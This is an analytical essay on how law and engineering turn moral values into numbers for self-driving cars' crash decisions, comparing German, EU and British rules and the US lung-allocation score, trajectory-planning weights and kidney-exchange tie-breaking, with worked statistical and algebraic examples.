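The ban on offsetting draws on a case about aircraft. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the German parliament allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner if the hijackers meant to use it to kill people on the ground. The Federal Constitutional Court struck this law down in 2006, relying on the first article of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, which makes human dignity inviolable. The court reasoned that a state that kills innocent passengers to save people on the ground uses their deaths as a tool for rescuing others, even if the passengers would probably have died soon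 anyway. Most German legal scholars take the same article to rule out any offsetting of lives.

The commission's members could not agree on how far this applies to cars. Their report cites the judgment but also gives a counterargument. An engineer doesn't know who will be in a crash, so if her program lowers every road user's risk equally, it is in everyone's interest when she writes it, including that of anyone it later kills. On this basis, the commission thought that minimising the number of victims could be compatible with human dignity. But it rejected the inference that lives may be offset against one another, and added that nobody has a duty to sacrifice himself for others. It also said a car might be permitted to minimise harm when several people are already in immediate danger, but acknowledged that its experts disagreed.

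One way to reconcile these statements is to distinguish between sparing some of the people already in a car's path and steering at someone who was safe. On that reading, a German car could swerve to hit one person in a group of three instead of all three. But it couldn't swerve at someone outside its path, even though most people would let Foot's tram driver turn towards a man on another track.

The argument from equal risk is weak because a rule rarely reduces everyone's risk equally. If a rule to protect the larger group saves ten people a year and kills two who would otherwise have lived, those two will usually be people who walk, cycle or drive alone. A widow who goes everywhere by herself may well be worse off under this rule, even though total deaths fall by eight.

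### Section 1e, clause by clause

The German parliament enacted much of what the commission had agreed on but left out the ban on offsetting. Its Autonomous Driving Act of July 2021 added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. Under this section, a car with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system that meets three requirements.

Clause (a) requires the maker to design the system to avoid and reduce harm. It doesn't define harm or specify how to add up the harm to different people, so an engineer can't tell from it whether two broken legs are worse than one serious head injury.

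Clause (b) covers crashes in which the car has to damage one legally protected interest or another. The system must take the importance of each interest into account and rank human life highest. A car should therefore hit a shop window to avoid a child, however expensive the window. The clause is less helpful when avoiding a tiny risk to a person would definitely damage property. If life had absolute priority, a car would have to wreck itself to spare a pedestrian a one-in-a-billion chance of death, so somebody still has to decide when a risk is too small to count.

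Clause (c) applies when the car can't avoid endangering someone's life and can only affect whose. The system may not give people different weights because of their personal characteristics. The car may still hit an old man and miss a young one, as long as their ages played no part in the choice. An engineer can check this in simulation by swapping the two men. If the car then takes a different path, and the men's positions and movements don't explain why, the software has probably broken the rule.

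Clause (c) also doesn't seem to stop the engineer who wants her car to leave extra room for children, because the clause covers only unavoidable harm to life. A car on an ordinary street can slow down for a child without choosing between the child and anyone else.

Parliament did not mention the number of victims in any of the three clauses. It neither copied the commission's ban on offsetting victims nor told carmakers to save as many people as possible. A carmaker could claim to comply whether its car steers towards the smaller group, always brakes in its lane or picks at random. Clause (a) favours steering towards the smaller group, since fewer deaths mean less harm, but the usual reading of the Basic Law counts against doing so. Until a court rules on this, carmakers will decide for themselves which approach to use.

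A Mercedes representative had said that in a crash the company's self-driving cars would put their owners' safety ahead of that of others, such as pedestrians. A government decree of June 2022 closed this gap by prohibiting cars from prioritizing their occupants' safety over other people's when they can protect the occupants only by endangering others' lives. Lawyers call this the "Mercedes rule".

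Under the decree, a passenger using the adjustable knob that Contissa and colleagues proposed could not give her own life a weight above one half. A setting of 0.6, which can make the car expose a stranger to the larger of two risks of death, would be illegal in Germany. But the decree doesn't forbid a car from putting pedestrians ahead of its passengers, so a knob that runs from impartial to altruistic could still be legal.

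The European Union adopted both prohibitions in August 2022, in its technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles. A car may not weight people by personal characteristics or put its occupants ahead of people outside it. Its collision-avoidance strategy should also take account of the vulnerability of road users. Like the German statute, the rules require the car to minimise risk but leave open whether it may steer at one person to save five. An expert group advising the European Commission in 2020 had also declined to give a concrete solution and recommended involving the public.

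### An answer from the right to life

People who think the law should let cars save the larger number can appeal to the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 2 protects the right to life, and the European Court of Human Rights has held that it requires states to prevent deaths as well as to refrain from causing them. A government that knows about a lethal danger has to take reasonable precautions, such as limiting drivers' blood alcohol.

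A car may be heading for five people and be able to turn towards one. If the state forbids the turn, it lets the five die. If it requires the turn, it bears some responsibility for the death of the one. If it makes no rule, it leaves the decision to a private company, and people still die. All three policies need a justification, and on this argument the state's duty to protect life may well favour saving the five.

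The comparison with the aircraft also fails under this argument. A missile is almost certain to kill everyone on board, and the pilot who fires it means to hit them. A car's software usually compares risks, and the person it swerves towards may well survive. The European Court of Human Rights has treated that difference as important. In 2002 Russian forces pumped gas into a Moscow theatre where terrorists were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than a hundred hostages died. In *Finogenov v. Russia* (2011), the court found that using the gas did not in itself violate the right to life, partly because the hostages had a real chance of survival, though it faulted the planning of the rescue. But the gas was also meant to save the hostages it endangered, whereas a pedestrian gains nothing when a car swerves at her.

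A defender of the German position can reasonably reply that the duty to protect life has limits. Nobody thinks it permits the police to kill an innocent man to save five others. Foot's judge also has a duty to protect the hostages, but it doesn't entitle him to frame someone. The Convention's exceptions also fit badly, since they cover acts such as defending people against unlawful violence, making an arrest and putting down a riot.

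Article 2 probably neither forbids nor requires a rule to save the larger number, and national parliaments probably have some freedom to decide. The more convincing part of the argument is that a legislature that makes no rule still affects who dies, because cars will be sold with some rule anyway. Germany's lack of a rule about numbers is therefore a decision, and its parliament owes the public a reason for it.

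### Britain's careful and competent driver

Two independent bodies that advise on law reform in Britain, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, were given the job of proposing a law. According to the consultation paper in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), they considered three possible standards for an automated vehicle. The lowest would only require it to be safer than the average driver, an average that includes people who drive drunk, tired or while looking at a phone. A higher one would require it to be as safe as a competent and careful driver. The most demanding was probably to match a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, since even careful drivers occasionally do. Everyone who responded wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. The Law Commissions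 reported in January 2022 and recommended that Parliament require the transport secretary to publish a standard, which would leave the decision to a minister who answers to Parliament.

The government proposed the "competent and careful" standard, which 56% of respondents to its consultation supported and 39% opposed. Several opponents thought the standard was too low, while others feared that automated vehicles couldn't meet it or that it wouldn't reduce collisions. Despite these differences, how safe a vehicle should be is close to a question about a single quantity, so a majority cycle is unlikely and a standard in the middle is hard to outvote, even if few people are enthusiastic about it.

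The Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires the government to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads should be safer than they would be without the authorised vehicles. A fleet could meet the first aim but not the second. For example, if cheap robotaxis drew passengers away from trains, people would travel many more miles by road, and deaths could rise even if every robotaxi drove carefully.

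Between June and September 2025, the government asked for evidence on what the principles should contain. The Department for Transport's (2026) separate summary of the responses, also titled *Automated vehicles*, covers 80 responses from 15 individuals and 65 organisations, including 11 safety and road user groups, nine insurers and seven vehicle developers or manufacturers. No organisation responded as a disability group, although many comments were about disabled people, including doubts that vehicles would recognise wheelchair users or people with guide dogs. Of the 59 respondents who said whether they wanted a principle on equality and fairness, 85% did. The few opponents argued that it was irrelevant to road safety or that international rules already covered it. Percentages from such a small and self-selected group show where the organised interests agree, but they don't measure public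 opinion.

The government published its draft on 17 June 2026. The Act allows a higher standard than that of careful and competent drivers, but the draft sets only an equivalent one. Several respondents had called this unambitious, and DG Cities, a consultancy, had found in a survey that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. The Department for Transport replied that nobody had given a measurable definition of a higher standard. It also feared that extra requirements would delay vehicles that might save lives.

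### Principles 6 and 7

The draft contains ten principles. A self-driving vehicle should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the road and the weather, and behave predictably. It should improve safety for everyone, take particular care around people at risk, respond to the emergency services, stay within the limits of its design, and suit the territory where it operates. The transport secretary must have "particular regard" to these principles when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle. They therefore carry significant weight, but a vehicle does not have to meet every one to be authorised.

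Principle 6 comes closest to addressing who should bear risk. It says that vehicles should improve road safety in Great Britain for all, and adds three instructions.

Under principle 6, the vehicle should seek to minimise risk to its occupants and to other road users, but it often can't do both. In simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues, the car that reduced the risk to others had to take on more risk itself. Principle 6 doesn't specify how to weigh one risk against the other.

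The vehicle should also avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", which implies that a proportionate increase is acceptable. If automated vehicles halved deaths among car occupants but raised deaths among cyclists by 5%, a minister could argue that the increase was proportionate. Elsewhere in the same consultation paper, the Department says that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. It would be better to write this much stricter rule into the principle, since it is close to the floor on risk that would protect a minority from decisions based on averages.

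Under the draft, a vehicle should seek to minimise potential harm when safety risks occur. Read literally, this means a car should steer towards one person instead of five. The drafters probably did not intend a subordinate sentence to settle whether some lives may be offset against others, but the wording doesn't exclude that reading.

Principle 7 says that vehicles should interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision. This includes being considerate around pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people. A car that cannot recognise children can hardly be considerate around them, so the principle gives developers a reason to build software that recognises age. German law forbids software to use age in a forced choice between lives. The two rules are compatible, because a car could slow down near a primary school and still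 give every life the same weight if its brakes failed.

Clinch and Chamberlayne, lawyers at the firm Stewarts, criticise both principles in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*. They argue that "be considerate around" sounds weaker than the standard the draft is supposed to set. They would also require vehicles to take active steps to minimise risk, not merely seek to minimise it, though they admit that this may be too ambitious at first. They are right about "considerate", which people use to describe drivers who wave others out of a junction. Stronger wording on risk in principle 6 would probably change less. Taken literally, minimising risk would mean not driving at all, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable whichever verb Parliament chooses.

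### Why Britain declined a number

Some people suggested a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department rejected this for several reasons. Crash statistics are available only after crashes have happened. A minister has to authorise a vehicle before it has driven in Britain at scale, and trials will be too small to give statistically significant results. It is also hard to choose a fair benchmark because some roads are much more dangerous than others, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions reliably.

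The statistical objection is a strong one where deaths are concerned. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out in 2016 how far a fleet would have to drive to prove itself. They started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). We want a distance so long that a fleet no safer than average would get through it without a death only 5% of the time. So we set e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, which gives

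*n* = ln 20 ÷ *r* = 3.00 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

This is the most favourable case, since it assumes that nobody dies. After a single death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim. British roads have roughly half the American death rate per mile, which would double the distance required without any deaths to about 550 million miles. The Act's benchmark is the careful driver, who presumably kills fewer people than the average one, so the true figure is higher still.

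The Department cites research by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, covering 56.7 million miles driven without a human up to January 2025, about a fifth of 275 million. A fleet as dangerous as the average American driver would have about a 54% chance of covering 56.7 million miles without a death, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would be very weak evidence of safety.

Fleets have grown quickly since then. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* cites an International Energy Agency estimate that private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles. If each vehicle drove 40,000 miles a year, together they would cover 320 million miles, more than the required distance. But several companies run these vehicles on different software, and each keeps changing its own, so miles driven by an earlier version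 are only indirect evidence about the current one.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so differences in injury rates can be detected sooner. Waymo reports that its vehicles have 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, 92% fewer that injure pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injure cyclists. A separate study of insurance claims found something similar. But these results come from one company's vehicles in American cities, mostly compared with average drivers. As the Department acknowledges, other operators may do worse, and so may any company on British roads.

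The same arithmetic makes principle 6 hard to test. If one road death in twenty is a cyclist's, a fleet would need to drive about 5.5 billion miles at the American death rate without killing a cyclist to show with 95% confidence that it is no more dangerous to them than human drivers are. Nobody will have that evidence for a long time. Anyone who wants to know whether automated vehicles are shifting risk onto cyclists will have to count injuries and near misses, which many respondents suggested in 2025, or measure how much room the vehicles leave them.

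So Britain will test behaviour instead. Two government agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use into a set of competencies for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, which would define a careful and competent driver as someone who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

The Department assumes, plausibly, that if each vehicle behaves like a careful driver, the fleet will be as safe as careful drivers are. But a learner who passes a driving test also knows a great deal that the test never covers, such as what a drunk man near a kerb might do next, and software can pass the same test without that knowledge. Some respondents also pointed out that automated vehicles may vary less than people do, and could therefore make the same mistake every time. A numerical safety target makes little sense before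 authorisation, but the case for one gets stronger once a fleet has driven enough miles to test whether it meets the target.

### After the consultation

The consultation closed in September 2026. The trade body ITS UK supported the draft in *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), as did techUK, which represents technology companies, in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. techUK backed the "careful and competent" standard and the decision to avoid numerical targets, but wanted more guidance on how the government would apply the principles. Industry's approval suggests that companies expect to meet the standard, but it doesn't show that the standard is too low.

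In October the Department still had the responses to analyse. Simon Lightwood, a transport minister, had told MPs in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that the final statement would go to Parliament for approval in 2027. The government also plans to consult on the wider rules, including how to license operators and investigate incidents. In late September Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) described that consultation as imminent, but techUK later expected it around the turn of the year. The government still aims to have the whole system running in 2027.

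International rules are further along but not yet formally adopted. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a United Nations forum had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The Korea Herald explains that countries voted on identical rules under two separate treaties. One, a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, lets a vehicle approved in one country go on sale in the others without further checks. More than half of the parties took part in the vote, which was unanimous. But the text was still a draft in the notice the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. At least 13 would have to object by the end of January 2027, which seems unlikely after a unanimous vote.

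The draft UN regulation also uses the competent and careful driver as its benchmark. This is one of the Department's reasons for not setting a higher standard, which would require manufacturers to show more in Britain than elsewhere. But manufacturers may not all apply the benchmark in the same way. In May 2026 Britain proposed a clarification to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), which will help people interpret the regulation. Each manufacturer could apply the benchmark by comparison with a reference driver or by assessing behaviour, and would explain its approach, so two companies could claim to meet the same standard on quite different evidence.

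The United States voted for the rules under the other treaty, a 1998 agreement that doesn't require members to accept each other's approvals, so a foreign approval won't replace American requirements. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and states largely decide whether and how driverless cars may operate. As of 2023, neither federal law nor any state's law dealt with crash dilemmas. Arizona, for example, requires a driverless car to obey traffic law and to reduce the risk of a crash if its system fails, typically by stopping.

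### One crash under both laws

A self-driving car with one passenger is travelling at 50 miles an hour on a country road when two cyclists collide and fall in front of it. It can't stop in time. The software estimates that if it brakes in its lane, each cyclist has a 40% chance of dying. If it mounts the footpath, it will hit an 80-year-old woman, who has a 50% chance of dying. If it steers into a tree, the passenger has a 30% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is therefore 0.8 for braking, 0.5 for the footpath and 0.3 for the tree.

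In Germany, the software may not count the woman's age against her or rule out hitting the tree on the grounds that the person at risk is inside the car. Without those reasons, the duty to reduce harm supports hitting the tree. The passenger also helps create the risks of traffic, so rule 9 protects him less than it protects the woman on the footpath. A lawyer for his family could still quote the commission's view that nobody has a duty to sacrifice himself for others, and the statute doesn't clearly resolve that objection.

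Without the tree, the car has to choose between the cyclists and the woman. Clause (a) favours the footpath, because 0.5 is less than 0.8. Rule 9 favours braking, because the woman wasn't involved, but parliament never enacted that part of the rule. Most makers would presumably program the car to brake in its lane, which is easier to defend in court, and German law would probably let them.

A British investigator who used the draft principles would probably begin several seconds earlier. She would ask why the car was going too fast to stop for cyclists it could see, whether it had left them enough room, and whether a careful driver would have slowed down when they began to wobble. If a careful driver would have slowed down, the car has failed principles 3 and 7, whatever it hit. These questions seem more useful for most real crashes, because a car that slows down in time does not have to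 choose what to hit.

The draft is much less helpful on the choice itself. Principle 6 favours the tree, or the footpath if there is no tree. But principle 1 requires the car to obey traffic law, which keeps cars off footpaths, and the draft doesn't rank the two principles. Nor does it expressly forbid software to give the woman less weight because she is eighty, although that would be hard to reconcile with being considerate around older adults. Britain could fix this by adding a sentence like the German clause (c) to principle 6. This would cost manufacturers almost nothing, since vehicles sold in the European Union already have to comply with the same rule.

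Even then, an engineer who has read both laws would not know how much extra risk her car may impose on its passenger to give a cyclist another half metre of room.

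## Turning agreed values into numbers

A committee can agree that donor lungs should go to the patients closest to death and to those who will live longest with a transplant, and still not know which of two patients should get the next pair. It also has to decide how much weight to give urgency relative to survival after transplant, which is a moral decision even when a statistician makes it.

Carmakers rarely publish their weights, but the people who allocate donor lungs in the United States publish theirs to four decimal places, so anyone can work out each weight's effect.

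### The lung score

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the American rules for allocating organs from dead donors. Until early 2023, it sorted lung patients into groups, such as patients with the donor's blood type within 250 nautical miles of the donor's hospital, and then ranked them by medical score within each group. A dying patient 251 nautical miles away could rank below a much healthier one at 249. Now each patient gets a score out of 100 whenever lungs become available, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The formula is in OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating the Lung Composite Allocation Score*, updated in May 2026.

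Each patient gets a rating between 0 and 100% for each of eight attributes. The formula multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results.

| Attribute | Weight | Who gets the most points |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 23.6111 | Patients likely to die soonest without a transplant |
| Survival | 23.6111 | Patients likely to live longest in the five years after one |
| Childhood | 18.8889 | Patients who joined the list before they turned 18 |
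| Distance | 15 | Patients whose hospital is near the donor's |
| Blood type | 4.7222 | Patients with type O |
| Antibodies | 4.7222 | Patients whose immune systems would attack most donors' lungs |
| Height | 4.7222 | Patients whom few donors' lungs would fit |
| Past donation | 4.7222 | Patients who once gave an organ themselves |

Urgency and survival are predictions. The guide's example is a 51-year-old man with emphysema. The urgency model converts his age, his need for oxygen, how far he can walk in six minutes and other measurements into values that add up to 1.12. Raising *e* to that power gives 3.06, and his chance of surviving to any day is a reference patient's chance raised to the power of 3.06. If the reference patient has a 90% chance of reaching a certain day, the man has a 72% chance. Adding up his chances for all 365 days gives the number of days he can expect to live in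 the next year without a transplant.

These two attributes contain moral decisions before anyone weighs them. The survival model stops at five years, so a patient who could live for another twenty gets no credit for the last fifteen. The score that OPTN used before 2023 stopped at one year. The urgency rating follows a curve, (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1)/24, where *d* is the patient's expected days of survival. A fall from 300 days to 200 raises the rating from 3% to 14%, but a fall from 100 days to 0 raises it from 39% to 100%. OPTN chose the curve to magnify differences among the sickest patients. That aim is reasonable, but the number 25 isn't a medical fact, and a larger one would favour the sickest even more.

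### Where the weights came from

Congress banned the sale of organs in the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984, and a federal regulation, the Final Rule, limits what a score may include. It requires allocation policies to rest on sound medical judgement, make the best use of organs, avoid wasting them and promote patients' access to transplants. It also forbids basing policies on where a patient lives or is listed, except where those aims require it. OPTN can therefore count distance on the grounds that moving lungs is slow and expensive, but not on the grounds that local people deserve local organs.

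Within these limits, OPTN invited public comment on the idea of a single score in 2019, as Alcorn (2019) describes in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, and again in 2020. It also ran a public paired-comparison exercise, and OPTN (2020) reported the results for different demographic groups and for particular pairs, such as urgency against survival. In this method, called the analytic hierarchy process, people say how many times as important one goal is as another. Someone who thinks urgency is twice as important as survival and four times as important as distance gives the three goals weights in the ratio 4:2:1, or about 57%, 29% and 14%.

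According to an analysis by Valapour and co-authors, several rounds of studying people's preferences led OPTN to give 15% of the score to biology (blood type, antibodies and height) and 20% to patient access. But the policymakers on the lung committee wanted further analysis of how different weights for urgency, survival and distance would affect patients.

They were right to be cautious, because "how important is urgency compared with distance?" has no definite meaning until someone says how urgent and how far. A public dashboard avoided this problem. According to the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021), users could change the weights, see how the list's order changed and compare two patients. People who can see which patient moves down the list understand much better what they are choosing.

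### Two patients and one weight

Suppose a donor's lungs suit two patients. Maria is very ill, and her hospital is 800 nautical miles from the donor's. Tom is less ill and would probably live longer with the lungs, and his hospital is 20 nautical miles from the donor's. Both are adults with the same blood type, height and antibodies, and neither has donated an organ, so they differ in only three attributes.

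When the score took effect in 2023, urgency and survival had weights of 25 each and distance had 10. In November 2025, OPTN's board voted to raise distance to 15 and cut every other weight in proportion (OPTN, *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*). The board also changed the curve that turns miles into a rating, but the table uses the new curve throughout to show the effect of the weights alone.

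| | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Expected days alive in the next year without a transplant | 73 | 219 |
| Expected days alive in the five years after one | 1,278 | 1,461 |
| Urgency rating | 50.6% | 10.9% |
| Survival rating | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Distance rating | 45.0% | 99.2% |
| Points from these attributes, old weights | 34.64 | 32.66 |
| Points from these attributes, new weights | 35.21 | 36.35 |

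Maria gets the lungs under the old weights and Tom gets them under the new ones, although nothing about either patient has changed. The order reverses when the weight on distance reaches about 13.2.

The board made the change because the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, had found that more lungs were going to patients out of sequence since the score took effect. OPTN hoped that shorter journeys would make lungs easier to place and the list easier to follow. But out-of-sequence allocation was already falling towards its earlier level, according to OPTN's summary of the meeting (OPTN, 2025). In the lung committee's hurried modelling, waiting-list deaths rose once the weight on distance went above 15%, and short patients were particularly sensitive to the change.

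The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patients' group that has campaigned against the new weights, describes the committee's opposition as unanimous. Every member was indeed uncomfortable with changing the score at that point, but the committee also voted 9 to 0, with three abstentions, that 15% was the most responsible choice if the board insisted on acting. The board then approved 15% by 30 votes to 2, and the change took effect in May 2026. There is a fair case for the change, since lungs deteriorate in transit and a list that people routinely bypass doesn't protect Maria either.

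The board may not have understood how it was trading distance against survival. Between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles, each extra mile now lowers a patient's score by 0.015 points, and each extra day of expected survival after the transplant raises it by 0.0129. A hundred extra miles therefore cancel out about 116 days of expected survival. With the old weight and the same curve, they would have cancelled out 73. The board voted on percentages, and a member who readily agreed to move five percentage points might have hesitated over the additional 43 days.

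The curve can matter as much as the weight. If the distance rating fell in a straight line from 100% at the donor's hospital to 0% at the longest possible distance, Maria would beat Tom by 4.7 points even with the weight at 15. If a committee consults the public on weights but leaves the curves to its analysts, the public has a say in only part of the decision.

Someone also has to choose which weights to cut. Neeraj Sinha, who works for a member institution of OPTN, argued in a personal comment to OPTN that any increase for distance should come entirely from the points for children. Other adults' points would not be cut, though Maria would still lose to Tom by 0.7. Children have many points to lose. Joining the list before 18 earns a patient 18.8889 points, as many as an adult gets for urgency when she can expect to live about 24 days. A patient who joins on her eighteenth birthday gets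 none of these points, even though she would have received all of them a day earlier. Sinha would have the points taper off until about age 21 instead.

### The correction for blood type O

Patients with blood type O can only take lungs from type O donors, but type O lungs can go to anyone. The old groups gave priority to patients who shared the donor's blood type, which reserved many type O lungs for the people who had no alternative. The new score replaced that priority with a few points for blood type.

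According to Sinha, transplant rates for type O patients fell significantly soon after the score took effect in March 2023, because the simulations had underestimated the effect of removing the priority. OPTN rescaled the blood type points that September so that type O patients got the full 5, and their transplant rates improved. This is one commenter's account, but the formula in the guide is consistent with it. The formula now divides each blood type's share of incompatible donors by the highest share, type O's. Without that step, the same curve would give a type O patient only 0.7 points more than a type A patient under today's weights, instead of 4.4.

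The correction only partly solved the problem. In October 2025 the lung committee was still working on a plan to improve access for type O patients (OPTN, 2025). In November the board voted to cut type O patients' points from 5 to 4.7222. A study by researchers at the Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University, summarised in the trade magazine RT, found that emphasising distance pushes patients with hard-to-match biology, such as type O, further down the list.

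Even so, the review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list since 2023, with better access for short patients and for women, although gaps remained for patients with blood type O. RT reports an analysis in which the most urgent 5% of patients were three times less likely to die waiting than under the rules before 2017. Surgery and organ preservation also improved over those years, so the score may not account for all of these gains.

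The committee had always meant to treat type O patients fairly and had given blood type a weight to do so. But the effect of a weight depends on who else is on the list and which other rules change at the same time. To check whether a formula respects an agreed value, a regulator has to look at who gets the organs as well as at the weights.

### The path of a car

A car's software can choose a path in much the same way. Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich published a planner of this kind in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023). It generates many possible paths for the next few seconds. For each one, it estimates the risk to every road user nearby, again measured as the expected severity of a collision. It compares the paths using five principles:

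- reduce the total risk to everyone
- give priority to the person at greatest risk
- keep the risks to different people as equal as possible
- give less weight to a risk that a road user has brought about, for example by breaking a traffic rule
- reject paths that put anyone above a maximum acceptable risk

Geisslinger and his co-authors tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. Few people would object to any of the five principles, but these principles conflict even in a simple case, such as when a car has two possible paths past a cyclist.

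| | Risk to the cyclist | Risk to the passenger | Total | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 0.030 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.030 |
| Path B | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.036 | 0.018 |

The first principle favours A and the second favours B. One way to combine them is to choose the path with the lower cost, where the cost is the total risk plus *w* times the largest individual risk. The two paths cost the same when

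0.032 + 0.030*w* = 0.036 + 0.018*w*,

which gives *w* = 1/3. Below that the car takes path A, and above it path B.

People can have an opinion about *w* once they know what it means. If the risks are chances of death and the situation arises a thousand times, path A kills 30 cyclists and 2 passengers, while path B kills 18 of each. Path B kills four more people in total but twelve fewer cyclists, the group in greatest danger. An engineer who sets *w* at 1/3 will accept one extra death overall for every three she prevents among the people most at risk. People in a workshop could discuss whether that is too many extra deaths or too few, but they would struggle to say what *w* should be.

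The third principle needs a weight too, and here one can at least rule out some values. Let the cost be the total risk plus *v* times the gap between the two people's risks. If the cyclist's risk is *a* and the passenger's is a smaller amount *b*, the cost is

*a* + *b* + *v*(*a* − *b*) = (1 + *v*)*a* + (1 − *v*)*b*.

When *v* is greater than 1, the passenger's risk has a negative coefficient, so the car can lower the value of its cost function by putting the passenger in more danger without helping the cyclist. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. An engineer can avoid it by keeping *v* below 1, but the algebra doesn't determine whether *v* should be 0.1 or 0.9.

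The last two principles can override the others. If the cyclist has jumped a red light and the planner therefore counts her risk at half, path A has a total of 0.017 and a largest risk of 0.015, against 0.027 and 0.018 for path B. Path A is then better on both measures, whatever the value of *w*. By contrast, a maximum acceptable risk of 0.020 rules out path A. A maximum of 0.015 rules out path B as well, and the car then needs a further rule for situations in which every path is unacceptable.

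Later work hasn't removed these choices. The balanced car that Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated in 2026 minimised the average of its own risk and everyone else's. That rule is simpler than five principles, but it still involves deciding how much a passenger counts. Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, suggest that developers turn values into ranked goals, then specify when the car should follow the ranking and when it should hand over control. A ranking avoids weights only if the higher goal always takes priority. For goals that need not always take priority, Rakow and colleagues propose patterns, such as putting the environment ahead of driving efficiency for more than half the distance travelled, but someone still has to choose that threshold.

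Their more useful proposal is a method for finding the numbers. A car that passes cyclists legally but too closely may intimidate them. Developers first model a car that gives little weight to cyclists' comfort, and search for situations in which its lawful driving would upset them. They show cyclists simulations of these situations, vary conditions such as the light and the road surface, and revise the model. This may reveal that splashing and noise matter as well as distance. After several rounds, the developers have numbers that people have reacted to in a recognisable situation, but the method does not determine how much risk a passenger should accept for the sake of cyclists' comfort.

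### Weights learned from comparisons

Another approach is to calculate the weights from people's choices. Rachel Freedman and colleagues did this for kidney exchange in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, which first appeared in 2018. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm finds the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Often several sets tie for the most, and the algorithm picks one of them for no moral reason.

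Freedman and her co-authors wanted to use the public's values to break these ties. They first asked one group which features of patients should matter, then had another group choose between two invented patients at a time. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and was either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission, giving eight profiles. Dickerson and colleagues later presented the same profiles to language models.

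A standard statistical model turns the choices into a score for each profile. A patient with score *s* is chosen over one with score *t* with probability *s*/(*s* + *t*), so a patient with a score of 1 is chosen over one with a score of 0.25 in 80% of comparisons. The algorithm still maximises the number of transplants first and uses the scores only to choose among sets of the same size, so the public's preferences never reduce the total number of transplants. In simulations, patients with favoured profiles got kidneys more often and the others less often.

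This is a modest and sensible use of public opinion, because something has to break the tie. But the survey determines less of the result than it seems to. Suppose two sets of swaps each provide three transplants. The patients in the first set have scores of 1, 0.01 and 0.01, and those in the second have 0.3 each. Adding the scores gives 1.02 for the first set and 0.90 for the second, so the first wins. An engineer could just as well add the base-10 logarithms of the scores, which gives −4 for the first and about −1.6 for the second, so the second wins.

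Both scales rank the individual patients in the same order and fit the survey equally well. The participants only compared one patient with another, so they never said whether one strongly favoured patient and two others should come before three moderately favoured ones. The engineer decides this when she picks a scale, probably without realising it. Asking people to compare a few groups of patients would be an easy way to find out what they think.

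Freedman's participants also chose the features. Drinking is a questionable one because many people regard heavy drinking as an illness. Others would refuse to let a survey decide whether the young take priority over the old.

### How the numbers go wrong

The weights a car gives to different lives may not appear in its code. In *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for them by changing one feature of a simulated crash and checking how the car's behaviour changed. They tested the driving system built into a commercial simulator. When a fast-moving car could not avoid a collision at a crossing, it hit a pedestrian rather than a boar. In another scenario, it tended to hit a girl rather than a woman.

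Presumably nobody at the company had decided that boars matter more than people. The system may have taken the path that was easiest to steer, even though a person was standing there. These are single examples from one simulator, not evidence about cars on the road, but they show why reading the code for moral rules isn't enough. Tang and colleagues also cite a study in which detection software missed children about 20% more often than adults. A planner that gives every life equal weight will still protect children less if the software fails to detect them.

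Tests also assign weights to values. Tang and colleagues require that a car be less likely to hit a human than a pet, so a car that hit the human 49% of the time and the pet 51% would pass. They also require the car to minimise casualties, and a car built to follow the German commission's ban on offsetting might fail that requirement.

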